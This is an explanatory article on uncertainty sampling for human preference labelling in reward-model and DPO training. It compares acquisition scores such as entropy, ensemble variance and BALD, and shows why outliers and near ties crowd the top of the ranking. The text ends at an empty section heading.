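# Uncertainty sampling for preference comparisons and the problem of outliers

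## Preference comparisons and the labelling loop

Uncertainty sampling is a method for choosing which examples people should label when labelling all of them would cost too much. A program ranks the unlabelled examples by how unsure the current model's prediction is, and people label the ones at the top. When developers train AI systems on human feedback, the examples are often pairs of outputs, and the label records which of the two a person prefers. The method seems suited to these comparisons because labels are scarce and the model's predictions already indicate where it is unsure. However, the top-ranked pairs may be poor choices for labelling, because people may split evenly on them, or the pairs may be garbled or so unlike the rest of the data that labelling them doesn't improve the model's predictions on other pairs.

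### From comparisons to scores

A preference pair is two outputs for the same prompt, one of which a labeller has judged better. In an example that Liu, Shi and Sun's survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) takes from PRISM, a public dataset of such judgements, the prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One language model answers only "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The labeller preferred the second answer. In robotics and games, the outputs are clips of behaviour. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors two clips, each one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. People find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one, and Lambert's textbook, also titled *Reinforcement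 Learning from Human Feedback*, gives this as a core intuition for why preference data works so well.

A pile of comparisons covers only the outputs that people have seen. To judge new ones, developers train a reward model, which gives each output a single score. They usually take a pretrained language model, remove its last layer and put in a layer that produces one number. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952, connects the scores to the labels:

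P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of outputs A and B. If r_A is 2 and r_B is 1, the gap is 1 and the formula gives 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73 in 100 judgements would favour A. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same 0.73 as scores of 2 and 1. Comparisons therefore determine only the differences between rewards, not their absolute level, as Liu and colleagues point out.

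Training adjusts the scores to make the labels people gave as probable as possible. A vote for A pushes the gap r_A − r_B up with a force of 1 − P, and a vote for B pushes it down with a force of P. In the example above, a vote for A has a force of 0.27 and a surprising vote for B a force of 0.73. Where the model already predicts A with 99% confidence, the likely vote for A has a force of only 0.01, so it barely changes the scores and the labeller's time is mostly wasted. This is the basic argument for labelling pairs whose predicted probability is near 0.5.

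### The loop

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) states the premise of the whole approach, which is that some pairs of responses are more useful to the learner than others. Procedures that try to find these pairs are called active learning. In the version for preferences that Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues describe in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the procedure starts with a pool of unlabelled pairs and then repeats a cycle of steps.

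1. People label a small set of pairs, typically drawn at random, since there is no trained model yet to rank anything.
2. Developers train the reward model on those labels.
3. The program runs the model over the pool, or over a random sample of it, and computes an acquisition score for each pair. This is the number that decides the pair's place in the ranking.
4. The pairs with the highest acquisition scores become the next batch.
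5. Labellers judge the batch, and its pairs move from the pool to the labelled set.
6. Developers retrain the model and return to the scoring step.

In the Stanford lecture slides *Model-Based Preference Optimization*, Truong ends the cycle when there is enough labelled data or the model is good enough. In uncertainty sampling, the acquisition score measures the model's uncertainty about a comparison. The simplest score is how close the predicted preference probability is to 0.5, while others use entropy or the disagreement between several models.

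In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) took 92,858 human-labelled comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and hid the labels. At each step, their program drew 16 pairs at random, picked the one with the highest acquisition score and uncovered its label, stopping after 4,096 labels. Because the labels already existed, Gleave and Irving could try several selection rules on the same data without paying anyone.

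Commercial labels arrive in larger, less frequent batches than this. Lambert describes a typical smaller contract as about six weeks of weekly deliveries, so a team that retrains after every delivery gets perhaps five chances to re-rank its pool. If something puts useless pairs at the top of the ranking, the team loses a week of labels before it can correct the fault. Retraining can be too slow even with a single user. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) collected 100 answers from each person in advance for its human trials, because updating the networks between questions took too long.

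### What a label costs

Gleave and Irving estimate that 100,000 comparisons, at five minutes each, would take over four years of full-time work. The five minutes are an assumption, and measured times vary greatly with what people have to read. Contractors in the experiments by Christiano and colleagues answered the average query in three to five seconds, so a whole experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. For *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 evaluators compared responses for helpfulness and harmlessness, and logged a mean of 56 to 57 seconds of active work per judgement. Annotators in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) needed 419 seconds for a plain choice between two long answers to a deliberately hard question. The 100,000 comparisons would take one person about ten months at one minute each and more than five and a half years at 419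 seconds each.

Prices vary just as much. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which curated preference data on a large scale, estimates $0.10 to $0.70 per annotated pair. Its team of fewer than 20 trained annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week over about nine months. At those rates, 100,000 pairs would cost at most $70,000 but take most of a year. Buying from a vendor costs more. Lambert puts the smaller, six-week contracts at around $500,000 each and says that much of the early data tends to be discarded.

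One usable label can also take several judgements. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset with over 6,400 annotators, three to five people independently judged each pair. The team kept the three judgements that agreed best, and dropped the pair if those three differed by more than two points in strength of preference. Under this protocol, a pair that divides people takes as much annotation work as any other but may yield no label, so any selection rule that favours such pairs spends that work on the pairs most likely to be dropped.

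Collecting fewer comparisons could also improve their quality, because labellers could spend longer on each. Gleave and Irving cite an earlier project by Ziegler and colleagues, who collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries and ended up with a model that copied the opening sentences of each article. Ziegler and colleagues blamed labellers under time pressure, who had favoured copied text because copying was a quick sign of accuracy.

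### Two kinds of uncertainty

A predicted probability near 0.5 can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the labels, and more data will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of data, and the right labels would reduce it.

Lambert's *Lecture 8* illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different language models for the same prompt. Neither poem is correct or incorrect. If readers divide evenly between them, 0.5 is the right prediction, and more votes won't move it closer to 0 or 1. The question about the South African president can illustrate epistemic uncertainty. A reward model trained on no comparisons about politics might score "Jacob Zuma" and the answer naming Ramaphosa about equally, though nearly every informed labeller would choose the same answer. A few labels on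 similar questions could change its prediction a lot.

The Bradley-Terry formula shows how much the difference matters. Let q be the share of labellers who would choose A. The average push that one label gives to the score gap is q(1 − P) − (1 − q)P, which simplifies to q − P. Suppose the model predicts 0.5 for both pairs, so a ranking by closeness to 0.5 places them equally. For the poems, q is 0.5 and the average push is zero, because each label gives a push of 0.5 in a random direction. If 95% of labellers would choose the Ramaphosa answer, the average push towards it is 0.45.

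Near ties can still be useful. Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors a button for "equally good", which their program recorded as half a vote for each clip, and another for clips that could not be compared, which it left out of the data. They remark that ties carry significant information as long as they are not too common. With an "equally good" button, one answer is enough to show that the two scores should be close. Some interfaces have no such option. Lambert describes an eight-point scale from early work at Anthropic that had no middle position, and the answers were reduced to a binary choice for training. A near tie on that scale is therefore recorded as a preference for one option, picked more or less at random.

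Labels for easy pairs contain some noise too. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the human answers at random, reasoning that people make mistakes at a constant rate even when the choice is obvious. This assumption caps the predicted probability at 95%, however large the gap in scores. Some apparent noise is also disagreement between people with stable but different tastes. A reward model that gives each output a single score has to treat this disagreement as irreducible, but Liu and colleagues describe models that also take information about the annotator as input and can learn some of these differences. Whether uncertainty is reducible therefore depends partly on the model's inputs.

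### Why random selection is the test

Almost any new batch of reliable labels improves a reward model, so rising accuracy is not evidence that a selection rule works. The rule has to be compared with a random baseline, which uses the same number of labels on pairs drawn at random from the same pool. A rule that does no better than this baseline adds work without reducing the number of labels needed.

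Random selection is harder to beat than it sounds. It needs no extra computation, and it samples common and rare pairs in proportion to how often they occur, so most labels go to the ordinary pairs that the model will mostly have to judge. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls this "cheap diversity". The study used direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Each cycle of selecting, labelling and updating took about 20.2 times as long with the study's uncertainty-based rule as with random selection. The labels came from AI judges, which answer quickly. With human labellers taking several minutes per pair, the extra computing time would matter less, but the rule would still have to save some labels to justify it.

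When uncertainty sampling only ties with random selection, the uncertainty estimates may be poor, or the formula that turns them into a ranking may be at fault. Gleave and Irving add that the pairs in a pool may be about equally informative, in which case no rule could do much better than chance. Pool size matters for a similar reason, because a ranking can't help much when there are few pairs to choose from. In the human trials for *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, each method picked 15 queries. Random selection did slightly better than selection by model disagreement when the pool held one person's 100 answers, and slightly worse when it held all six people's 600 answers. Disagreement did consistently better than random selection on the full dataset, which offered far more queries. The first two gaps are small, but their direction is what we would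 expect if ranking helps more in larger pools.

It also matters whether the labels come from a person or a program. Many experiments use a program that knows the true reward and always prefers the clip with more of it. Its labels contain no mistakes or inconsistencies of taste, which removes most of the aleatoric uncertainty and therefore one of the main hazards of asking about uncertain pairs. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) used such labels in its main experiments. When the researchers switched to crowd-sourced human labels, no method did better with active selection than with random selection. This trial is weak evidence because none of the methods fitted the human labels well, and the researchers had designed their method for a single annotator. Still, a method that beats random selection with synthetic labels may not do so with human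 ones.

### Fixed pools and newly made pairs

The loop described so far picks from existing pairs. Gleave and Irving warn that this may understate what active learning can do, because newly written summaries might make more informative pairs than any in the dataset.

Many systems keep producing new material. Christiano and colleagues drew their clips from an agent that was still learning, so the candidates changed as its behaviour changed. Oh and colleagues had the current language model write several new responses to each prompt in every round, and selected among those. Lambert explains that developers want comparisons between outputs of the model they are training, or a closely related one, because different models write in different patterns. A pool that is representative in the first week can be unrepresentative by the sixth.

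Both of these systems still select from outputs that have already been generated. A further step is to generate outputs specifically for the comparison. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) already lists active query synthesis as an option. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which presents a pipeline for building preference datasets, describes choosing which models to ask for responses, rather than choosing among finished responses, as a high priority. Kaufmann and colleagues see a new trade-off for learning agents, since producing behaviour that would make an informative comparison leaves less time for behaviour that currently looks good.

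Generating pairs also changes the outlier problem. A fixed pool contains a limited number of strange pairs, and developers can inspect it before paying for labels. A search that constructs pairs to maximise uncertainty has no such limit, and may well produce pairs that no labeller could sensibly compare.

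## How uncertainty scores rank the pairs

The simplest acquisition scores use only P, the probability that output A will win the comparison. Others measure how much several predictions for the same pair differ.

### Scores from a single probability

The lecture slides *Active Learning* (2014) list three common measures of uncertainty. Least confidence is one minus the probability of the most likely label. Margin is the difference between the probabilities of the two most likely labels, so a small margin means high uncertainty. Entropy measures how unpredictable the label is, and runs from 0 bits for a certain outcome to 1 bit for a fair coin. A preference pair has only two possible labels, with probabilities P and 1 − P, which gives these formulas:

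- Least confidence = 1 − max(P, 1 − P)
- Margin = |P − (1 − P)| = |2P − 1|
- Entropy = h(P) = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂ (1 − P)

With two labels, all three measures produce the same ranking. Let m be the larger of P and 1 − P. Least confidence is 1 − m, the margin is 2m − 1, and the entropy falls steadily from 1 bit to 0 as m rises from 0.5 to 1. Each measure depends only on m and ranks the pairs with the smallest m first. In the Bradley-Terry model, these are the pairs whose reward scores are closest together. A gap of 1 between the reward scores gives a least confidence of 0.27, a margin of 0.46 and an entropy of 0.84 bits. A gap of 3 gives about 0.05, 0.9 and 0.28 bits, so all three measures rank the second pair lower.

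Li, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Ocean Data Quality Assessment through Outlier Detection-enhanced Active Learning*, note the same equivalence for a program that sorts ocean measurements into good and bad. An experiment comparing the three scores on preference pairs would find no difference between them, except in how ties were broken.

With a third label, margin, least confidence and entropy could rank pairs differently. For example, a model that predicts "equally good" as a separate outcome might give the three labels probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for one pair, and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for another. The first pair is more uncertain by margin (0 against 0.1, where smaller means more uncertain), but the second is more uncertain by least confidence (0.6 against 0.5) and entropy (1.57 bits against 1). The Bradley-Terry model has no third outcome, and Christiano and colleagues kept the number of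 labels at two by recording a tie as half a vote for each side.

### Scores from disagreement

P alone does not show why the model is unsure. One way to find out is to use an ensemble, a set of K models trained for the same task. The models give K probabilities for each pair, P₁ to P_K. Their mean, P̄, can replace P in the formulas above, and their spread around the mean estimates epistemic uncertainty.

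Gleave and Irving measured the spread with the ordinary variance:

Variance = (1/K) Σ (P_k − P̄)²

*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* used a coarser score that counts the ensemble members' votes. If a fraction p of the members rate the first clip higher, the score is p(1 − p), which is highest when the votes split evenly. The score does not depend on how far each member's probability is from 0.5, so two members with probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 produce the same score as two with 0.01 and 0.99.

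Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, proposed a score based on entropy, which they called Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD. For an ensemble it is:

BALD = h(P̄) − (1/K) Σ h(P_k)

The first term is the entropy of the ensemble's mean prediction, which includes both kinds of uncertainty. The second is the average entropy of the members' individual predictions, which estimates how unpredictable the label would remain if we knew which member was right. Subtracting it leaves the uncertainty that comes from disagreement. The score is high when the members make confident predictions that contradict one another.

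The formula uses entropy because a program should ideally choose the pair whose label is expected to remove the most uncertainty about the model's parameters. Calculating this directly means updating the model once for either possible answer to every candidate pair, or 20,000 updates for 10,000 pairs. Houlsby and colleagues rearranged the quantity into a form that needs only the current model's predictions. They also showed that the method works for preferences if the program treats a pair as a single input, described by the difference between its two scores.

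An example with three ensemble members and four pairs shows how the rankings differ. Pair D contains garbled text.

| Pair | Members' probabilities | Mean | Entropy of the mean (bits) | Variance | BALD (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.107 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.007 | 0.03 |
| D | 0.02, 0.5, 0.98 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.154 | 0.57 |

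Entropy gives A, B and D the same score, so their order depends on how the program breaks ties. All three members predict that the two responses in A are equally likely to be preferred, so a label on it would probably give them no new information. Their predictions for B conflict, so a label would count against at least one of them. Variance and BALD distinguish these cases and move A to the bottom. They also move the garbled pair to the top, because the members disagree about it most.

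We can check the BALD score of D by hand. Before any label arrives, the three members are equally credible, so the uncertainty about which one is right is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The members assign probabilities of 0.02, 0.5 and 0.98 to a vote for the first output. After such a vote, Bayes' rule gives them credibilities of about 0.01, 0.33 and 0.65, which leaves 1.01 bits of uncertainty. The label has removed 0.57 bits, the same as the score in the table. A vote for the second output would remove just as much, but would favour the first member instead of the third.

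If labellers choose at random when the text is garbled, the first label will randomly favour one of the two confident members. Further labels would gradually favour the member at 0.5, which is right about this pair, but they would show only that people guess when they can't read the text. BALD measures information about the parameters, whether or not that information helps with ordinary pairs.

### When the scores agree and when they don't

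Entropy works well as a substitute for BALD if the labels are equally noisy for every pair, because the second term of the BALD formula is then roughly constant, and subtracting a constant doesn't change a ranking. Houlsby and colleagues point out that an older method, maximum entropy sampling, drops this term because it was designed for regression problems with the same noise everywhere. They write that in classification, the method can keep choosing points near the decision boundary or in regions with very noisy labels. Gleave and Irving make a similar point about comparisons between summaries, where the noise varies greatly from pair to pair. A pool that mixes near ties with clear-cut pairs doesn't meet the condition, because the near ties have noisier labels.

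Variance and BALD agree more often. They order the four pairs identically. When the members' predictions are close together, BALD is approximately the variance divided by 1.39 × P̄(1 − P̄). This divisor is largest at a mean of 0.5, so the same variance produces a higher BALD score when the mean is close to 0 or 1. For example, predictions of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 have a variance of 0.0067 and a BALD score of 0.02 bits. Predictions of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.16 have a smaller variance, 0.005, but a higher BALD score, 0.06 bits. In the second case, two members almost rule out a vote for A, so such a vote would be strong evidence against them.

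The difference matters when comparing experiments. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, used BALD as a baseline and described it as equivalent to the rule that Gleave and Irving had tested. But Gleave and Irving describe their rule as using the variance of the members' probabilities. The two rules are different, though they would probably pick many of the same pairs.

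Gleave and Irving also tried Thompson sampling, which uses an ensemble without measuring its disagreement. It picks one member at random and selects the data point that member gives the highest reward. Their description doesn't specify how to combine the rewards of two summaries into one number for the pair. The probabilities in the table above depend only on the differences between rewards, so they aren't enough to apply this rule, which needs the rewards themselves.

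Thompson sampling suits problems where each selection also has a payoff, because it favours promising options but still tries others when the members disagree about them. A doctor choosing between treatments, for example, wants to learn which is better and also wants the current patient to recover. Labelling two excellent summaries has no such payoff if the only aim is an accurate reward model. Ranking the whole pool by reward also depends partly on how summaries of different posts compare, which the labels don't directly determine because each one compares two summaries of the same post.

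### Where the members come from

The quality of the disagreement scores depends on the predictions used to compute them. Gleave and Irving started every ensemble member from the same pretrained language model and trained the entire network. The members differed only because each started with its own random last layer and trained on its own random sample of the data. For each member, every comparison was given a weight of 2 or 0 with equal probability, so each member trained on about half of the comparisons. Gleave and Irving suspect that members built from one pretrained model stay too similar for their disagreement to be informative. In the control tasks of *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, however, different random starting points were enough to produce diverse reward functions.

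Training several complete language models takes a lot of compute. Melo and colleagues instead ran a single language model over the data once, without changing its weights, and stored the features from its last layer. They then trained an ensemble of small networks, with a few million parameters each, on those features. This let them use base models of up to 140 billion parameters on a single graphics processor. However, every member of the ensemble receives the same features. If these are nearly identical for a correct answer and a subtly wrong one, the members will have trouble distinguishing the two answers and may well all miss the error.

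Dropout can produce several predictions from one network. It switches off a random selection of units at each training step. If it stays on during prediction, repeated passes over the same pair give different rewards, so each pass can serve as a member of an ensemble. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* applied dropout to the last layer only.

A last-layer Bayesian method replaces the collection of members with a formula. The last layer of a reward model computes a weighted sum of features, so r = w·φ, where φ stands for the features of an output and w for the weights. Instead of one best value for w, the method keeps a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with mean w̄ and covariance matrix Σ. For a pair whose features differ by d, the gap between the rewards then also has a Gaussian distribution:

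Mean gap: μ = w̄·d
Variance of the gap: σ² = dᵀΣd

The program can draw as many values of the gap as it likes from this distribution, turn each into a probability and compute any of the scores above. It can also skip the drawing. Houlsby and colleagues worked with Gaussian processes, models that put a probability distribution directly over scoring functions, and derived an approximation to BALD for a Gaussian gap. It uses the cumulative normal curve Φ in place of the logistic function:

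BALD ≈ h(Φ(μ / √(σ² + 1))) − C exp(−μ² / (2(σ² + C²))) / √(σ² + C²), where C = √(π ln 2 / 2) ≈ 1.04

Any pair with a mean gap of zero has an entropy of 1 bit, but its BALD score depends on σ. If σ is 0.2, the data have already shown that the outputs are about equally good, and BALD is only 0.02 bits. If σ is 2, the gap could easily be large in either direction, and BALD is 0.54 bits. The covariance Σ shrinks in directions that the labelled pairs have covered, so σ stays large for pairs whose outputs differ in other directions.

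### Drawing a batch

To fill a batch, a program usually scores a large random sample of candidates and keeps the highest-scoring ones. In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) kept 128 of 2,048 candidates per round in a summarisation task, and 128 of 4,000 in a task about film reviews. The summarisation ratio, 1 in 16, is the same as in Gleave and Irving's rule of taking the best of 16 random pairs.

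The ratio of pairs scored to pairs selected determines how extreme the selected pairs are. Suppose that 1% of the pairs in a pool always get the highest scores. The highest-scoring of 16 random pairs would be one of them about 15% of the time, and the top 128 of 2,048 random pairs would include about 20 of them, or 16% of the batch. Ranking all 92,858 pairs in Gleave and Irving's pool and keeping the top 128 would fill the whole batch from that 1%, which has over 900 pairs. Scoring only a modest random sample therefore limits both the harm when the highest-scoring pairs are bad and the benefit when they are good.

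Taking the top of a ranking also ignores overlap within the batch. According to *BatchBALD* (2019), BALD's original purpose was to pick one item at a time and retrain immediately, but applications usually take the items with the highest individual scores. This treats the value of a batch as the sum of the separate scores:

Batch score = BALD(pair 1) + BALD(pair 2) + … + BALD(pair b)

For ten copies of pair D, the sum is 5.7 bits. But the initial uncertainty about which of the three members is right was only 1.58 bits, so ten labels can't remove 5.7. If the program retrained after the first label, the scores of the remaining copies would usually fall. Within a batch, all the copies keep their original score and enter the batch together.

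Exact copies are rare in preference data, but near copies are common because a dataset often contains several pairs for one prompt. Melo and colleagues used the same Reddit summaries as Gleave and Irving, and their pool of roughly 92,000 pairs had only about 14,000 distinct prompts, between six and seven pairs for each. Only about 70% of the prompts in the batches BALD selected were distinct. Melo and colleagues' own rule adds a term that rewards spreading the batch over different prompts.

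### Selection for direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model, so it isn't obvious where an acquisition score should come from. Muldrew and colleagues took it from the language model itself. DPO defines an implicit reward for each output:

r̂(x, y) = β log(p_θ(y|x) / p_θ₀(y|x))

Here x is the prompt, y is the output, p_θ is the probability that the current model would write y, p_θ₀ is the same probability for the model before training, and β is a constant. The implicit reward is positive when training has made the output more likely. The difference between two implicit rewards goes into the Bradley-Terry formula as an ordinary reward gap would.

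Muldrew and colleagues combined this with a measure of how unpredictable the model's output is. In the summarisation task, each round of the combined rule worked as follows.

1. The program drew 8,192 prompts at random and estimated the entropy of the model's output for each, by sampling eight completions and averaging their negative log-probabilities.
2. It kept the 2,048 prompts with the highest entropy and generated a pair of completions for each.
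3. It calculated the absolute difference between the two implicit rewards in every pair.
4. It sent the 128 pairs with the largest differences to the labeller.

The final step selects pairs from the opposite end of the ranking from uncertainty sampling. A large difference means that the model strongly predicts which output will win, so Muldrew and colleagues call their score "preference certainty". The entropy in the first step measures uncertainty about what the model will write, not about which output people will prefer. It also depends on length, because the log-probability of a completion is a sum over its tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). Prompts that call for longer completions will tend to rank higher for that reason alone.

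Muldrew and colleagues chose pairs with large score gaps to find predictions that are confident and wrong. In DPO, as with an ordinary reward model, a label pushes the score gap harder when the model gave that label a lower probability. If 95% of labellers would choose output A, the average push towards A is 0.45 when the model gives A a probability of 0.5, and 0.9 when the model gives it 0.05.

The benefit depends on how often the confident predictions are wrong. Let P be the probability of the output that the model favours, and e the share of these pairs on which the label goes the other way. The average size of the push, ignoring its direction, is 0.5 + (e − 0.5)(2P − 1). At P = 0.95 and e = 0.2 this is 0.23, less than half of the 0.5 that any pair with P = 0.5 would give. Confident pairs produce larger pushes on average only when the model is wrong on more than half of them. This comparison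 is incomplete, because pushes tend to cancel out on pairs where either label is equally likely, and because the size of an update also depends on the texts. But it explains why Muldrew and colleagues present the rule as suited to the early stages of training, when the model still makes many mistakes. The rule can't help before training starts, because the current model and the original model are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and there are no differences to rank.

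The rule also needs a consistent labeller, because a mistaken label on a pair that the model predicts correctly and confidently affects the model as much as a genuine correction would. Muldrew and colleagues used AI models as labellers, and tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 by having each judge the same 50 pairs twice. GPT-4 gave the same judgement both times for more than 90% of the pairs and GPT-3.5 for only about 60%, so they chose GPT-4 despite its higher cost.

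The first step adds much computation. It requires eight completions for each of 8,192 prompts, or 65,536 per round, whereas the preference-certainty score alone needs two completions for each of 2,048 prompts, or 4,096. Muldrew and colleagues recommend using preference certainty alone, partly because the entropy estimate complicates the procedure.

The preference-certainty score would reverse the entropy ranking if it were applied to the mean predictions in the four-pair example. Pair C would come first with a reward gap of 1.39, while A, B and D have a gap of zero. The garbled pair, D, would rank low only because averaging hides the members' confidence. DPO normally trains one model, whose predictions correspond to those of a single member. If that model gave pair D a probability of 0.98, the gap would be 3.89 and the garbled pair would again rank first.

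## Why the top of the ranking fills with outliers

The garbled pair in the four-pair example ranked first under both variance and BALD. Garbled text is only one reason a pair can score highly without being worth labelling. An outlier is a pair unlike most of the pool, or one whose label the model can't learn to predict. It is harmful when labelling it doesn't improve predictions on ordinary pairs. Ranking by uncertainty can pick such pairs far more often than random selection would.

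### Where harmful pairs come from

| Cause | Example | Do labellers agree? | Scores that may rank it too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near tie | Asked when water boils, one output answers "Water boils at 100 °C at sea level" and the other "At sea level, water boils at 100 °C" | No, they pick almost at random | Entropy, margin, least confidence |
| Disagreement or error | Asked whether a gold or silver necklace is the better gift, one output takes 356 words and the other 53 | No, they differ in taste | Entropy if the model has learned that votes split; variance and BALD if ensemble members have learned from different votes |
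| Malformed or off-topic text | Asked to summarise a post about a rent dispute, one output repeats a single word and the other is a cookie notice | No, they guess | Variance, BALD |
| Missing facts | Asked how many people came to last Tuesday's council meeting, one output answers 41 and the other 58 | Yes, if they have the minutes | Both kinds |

As with the goldfish poems, entropy can put a near tie at the top of the ranking even when the model already predicts it correctly. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) asked three annotators to estimate, for each of 150 pairs, how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. A reward model's predictions differed from these estimates by 0.18 on average for the 26 pairs whose answers paraphrased each other, and by 0.24 for the other 124. The sample is small, but the model had, if anything, less to learn from the paraphrases.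 *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) treats the unreliability of ambiguous comparisons as a problem in its own right, and looks for informative questions that people can still answer with confidence.

Labellers often disagree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in *Diverging Preferences*, MultiPref (the source of the necklace question) and HelpSteer2, in which several people had judged every pair. Annotators held opposing preferences on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. When the researchers sorted a sample of disputes by cause, length contributed to 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Errors and degenerate outputs contributed to 14% and 24%, respectively.

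These disputed pairs don't necessarily rank as uncertain. Zhang and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry model on the majority votes in MultiPref and tested it on 500 other pairs. The model gave its favoured response an average probability of 0.79 on pairs where annotators agreed, and about the same on disputed pairs. The average was 0.66 on pairs that most annotators had called ties. This suggests that entropy moves near ties up the ranking more reliably than disputed pairs.

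Labelling mistakes in earlier batches can make the predictions of an ensemble's members diverge on similar pairs, which raises those pairs' variance and BALD scores. A mistake can't raise the mislabelled pair's own score, because the program computes that score before anyone labels the pair.

Malformed text mainly affects scores based on disagreement. In the last-layer method, doubling the difference between the two outputs' features quadruples the variance of the reward gap, so text with extreme features can score very highly even if no ordinary pair shares them. A pair with one bad output isn't necessarily harmful, because nearly everyone would prefer a fluent summary to one word repeated over and over, so the label is reliable and easy to learn.

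The council meeting pair has reliable labels too, because everyone who has the minutes gives the same answer. Collecting several votes would expose a near tie but not this problem. The reward model receives only the text of the two outputs, and the numbers 41 and 58 don't help it predict attendance at the next meeting. More labels could reduce the uncertainty of a model that could look up the minutes, but for this model the uncertainty behaves like noise. Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Outliers!*, describe groups of similar cases among questions about images, such as those that require outside knowledge. They explain that entropy selects these questions because the model has low confidence in its answers, and that BALD selects them because the model's predictions also vary.

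### How 3% of the pool becomes 74% of the batch

Consider a toy pool of 10,000 pairs with uncertainty scores roughly between 0 and 1. The scores of 9,700 ordinary pairs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.12. The other 300 pairs are outliers, with a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.05. A program that labels the top 100 in effect sets a cutoff t that satisfies:

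9,700 × Q((t − 0.50) / 0.12) + 300 × Q((t − 0.80) / 0.05) = 100

Here Q(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies more than z standard deviations above its mean. The solution is t ≈ 0.834. About one in four outliers scores above this cutoff, compared with one in 370 ordinary pairs. The batch therefore contains about 74 outliers and 26 ordinary pairs, whereas a random batch would contain about three outliers.

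The result depends on the assumptions. The table below changes one of them at a time.

| Pool or selection rule | Outliers among 100 selected pairs |
|---|---|
| Original toy pool | 74 |
| Outliers make up 1% of the pool instead of 3% | 46 |
| Outliers have a mean score of 0.70 instead of 0.80 | 14 |
| Pool of 1,000 pairs | 30 |
| Pool of 100,000 pairs | 61 |
| Original pool, but each selection is the best of 16 random pairs | 34 |

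How highly the outliers score matters more than how many there are. With two thirds fewer outliers, they still fill nearly half the batch, but lowering their mean score by 0.10 removes most of them from it. Pool size has a less regular effect. A pool of 1,000 pairs has only 30 outliers, and nearly all of them enter the batch. The outliers' share of the batch is slightly lower at 100,000 pairs than at 10,000, because the scores of ordinary pairs are more spread out and a few ordinary pairs score higher than almost every outlier.

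The toy pool keeps the same mixture of pairs as it grows, but in practice a larger pool usually contains more extreme items. Kirsch, Rainforth and Gal (2021) argue in *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* that adding items can't make a pool less diverse, and that BALD tends to select unusual items because they are far from the other data. In their example, a model fits a curve to points on a line, and the BALD score keeps rising with distance from the labelled points. The larger the pool, the further away its most extreme point is likely to be, and the less that point reveals about the region of interest.

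*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) gives a limiting case of the same problem. Suppose a model has to predict a smooth curve only between 0 and 1, and a program takes M measurements of the curve at positions M, 2M, 3M and so on up to M². As M grows, the BALD score of the whole set rises without limit, because each measurement gives information about a new part of the curve, while the information about the part between 0 and 1 falls to zero.

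The researchers also tested the effect of pool size. They generated points in a plane, trained a model to sort them into two classes, and used BALD to choose points to label until the model had 50 labels. Accuracy fell as the pool grew, and over 100 runs with a pool of 100,000 points, BALD did much worse than random selection. The pool and the test data came from the same distribution, so a mismatch can't explain the failure. The experiment demonstrates the mechanism, but we can't infer from two-dimensional points how large the effect would be for preference pairs.

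The result also depends on how the model represents its inputs, since that determines which items look far away. *Making Better Use of Unlabelled Data in Bayesian Active Learning* (2024) tested BALD on images of handwritten digits. BALD lost its clear advantage over random selection when the image features came from a different pretrained network.

Errors in the scores add to the problem, because choosing the highest-scoring pairs selects those whose scores happen to be too high as well as those that are truly informative. In a test with known label probabilities, Gleave and Irving found a rank correlation of at most 0.36 between an ensemble's variance and the model's actual error. If both quantities were normally distributed with that correlation, the top 1% of pairs by variance would average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean in variance but only about one in error, so most of their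 excess variance would be unrelated to the model's error.

### What the model loses

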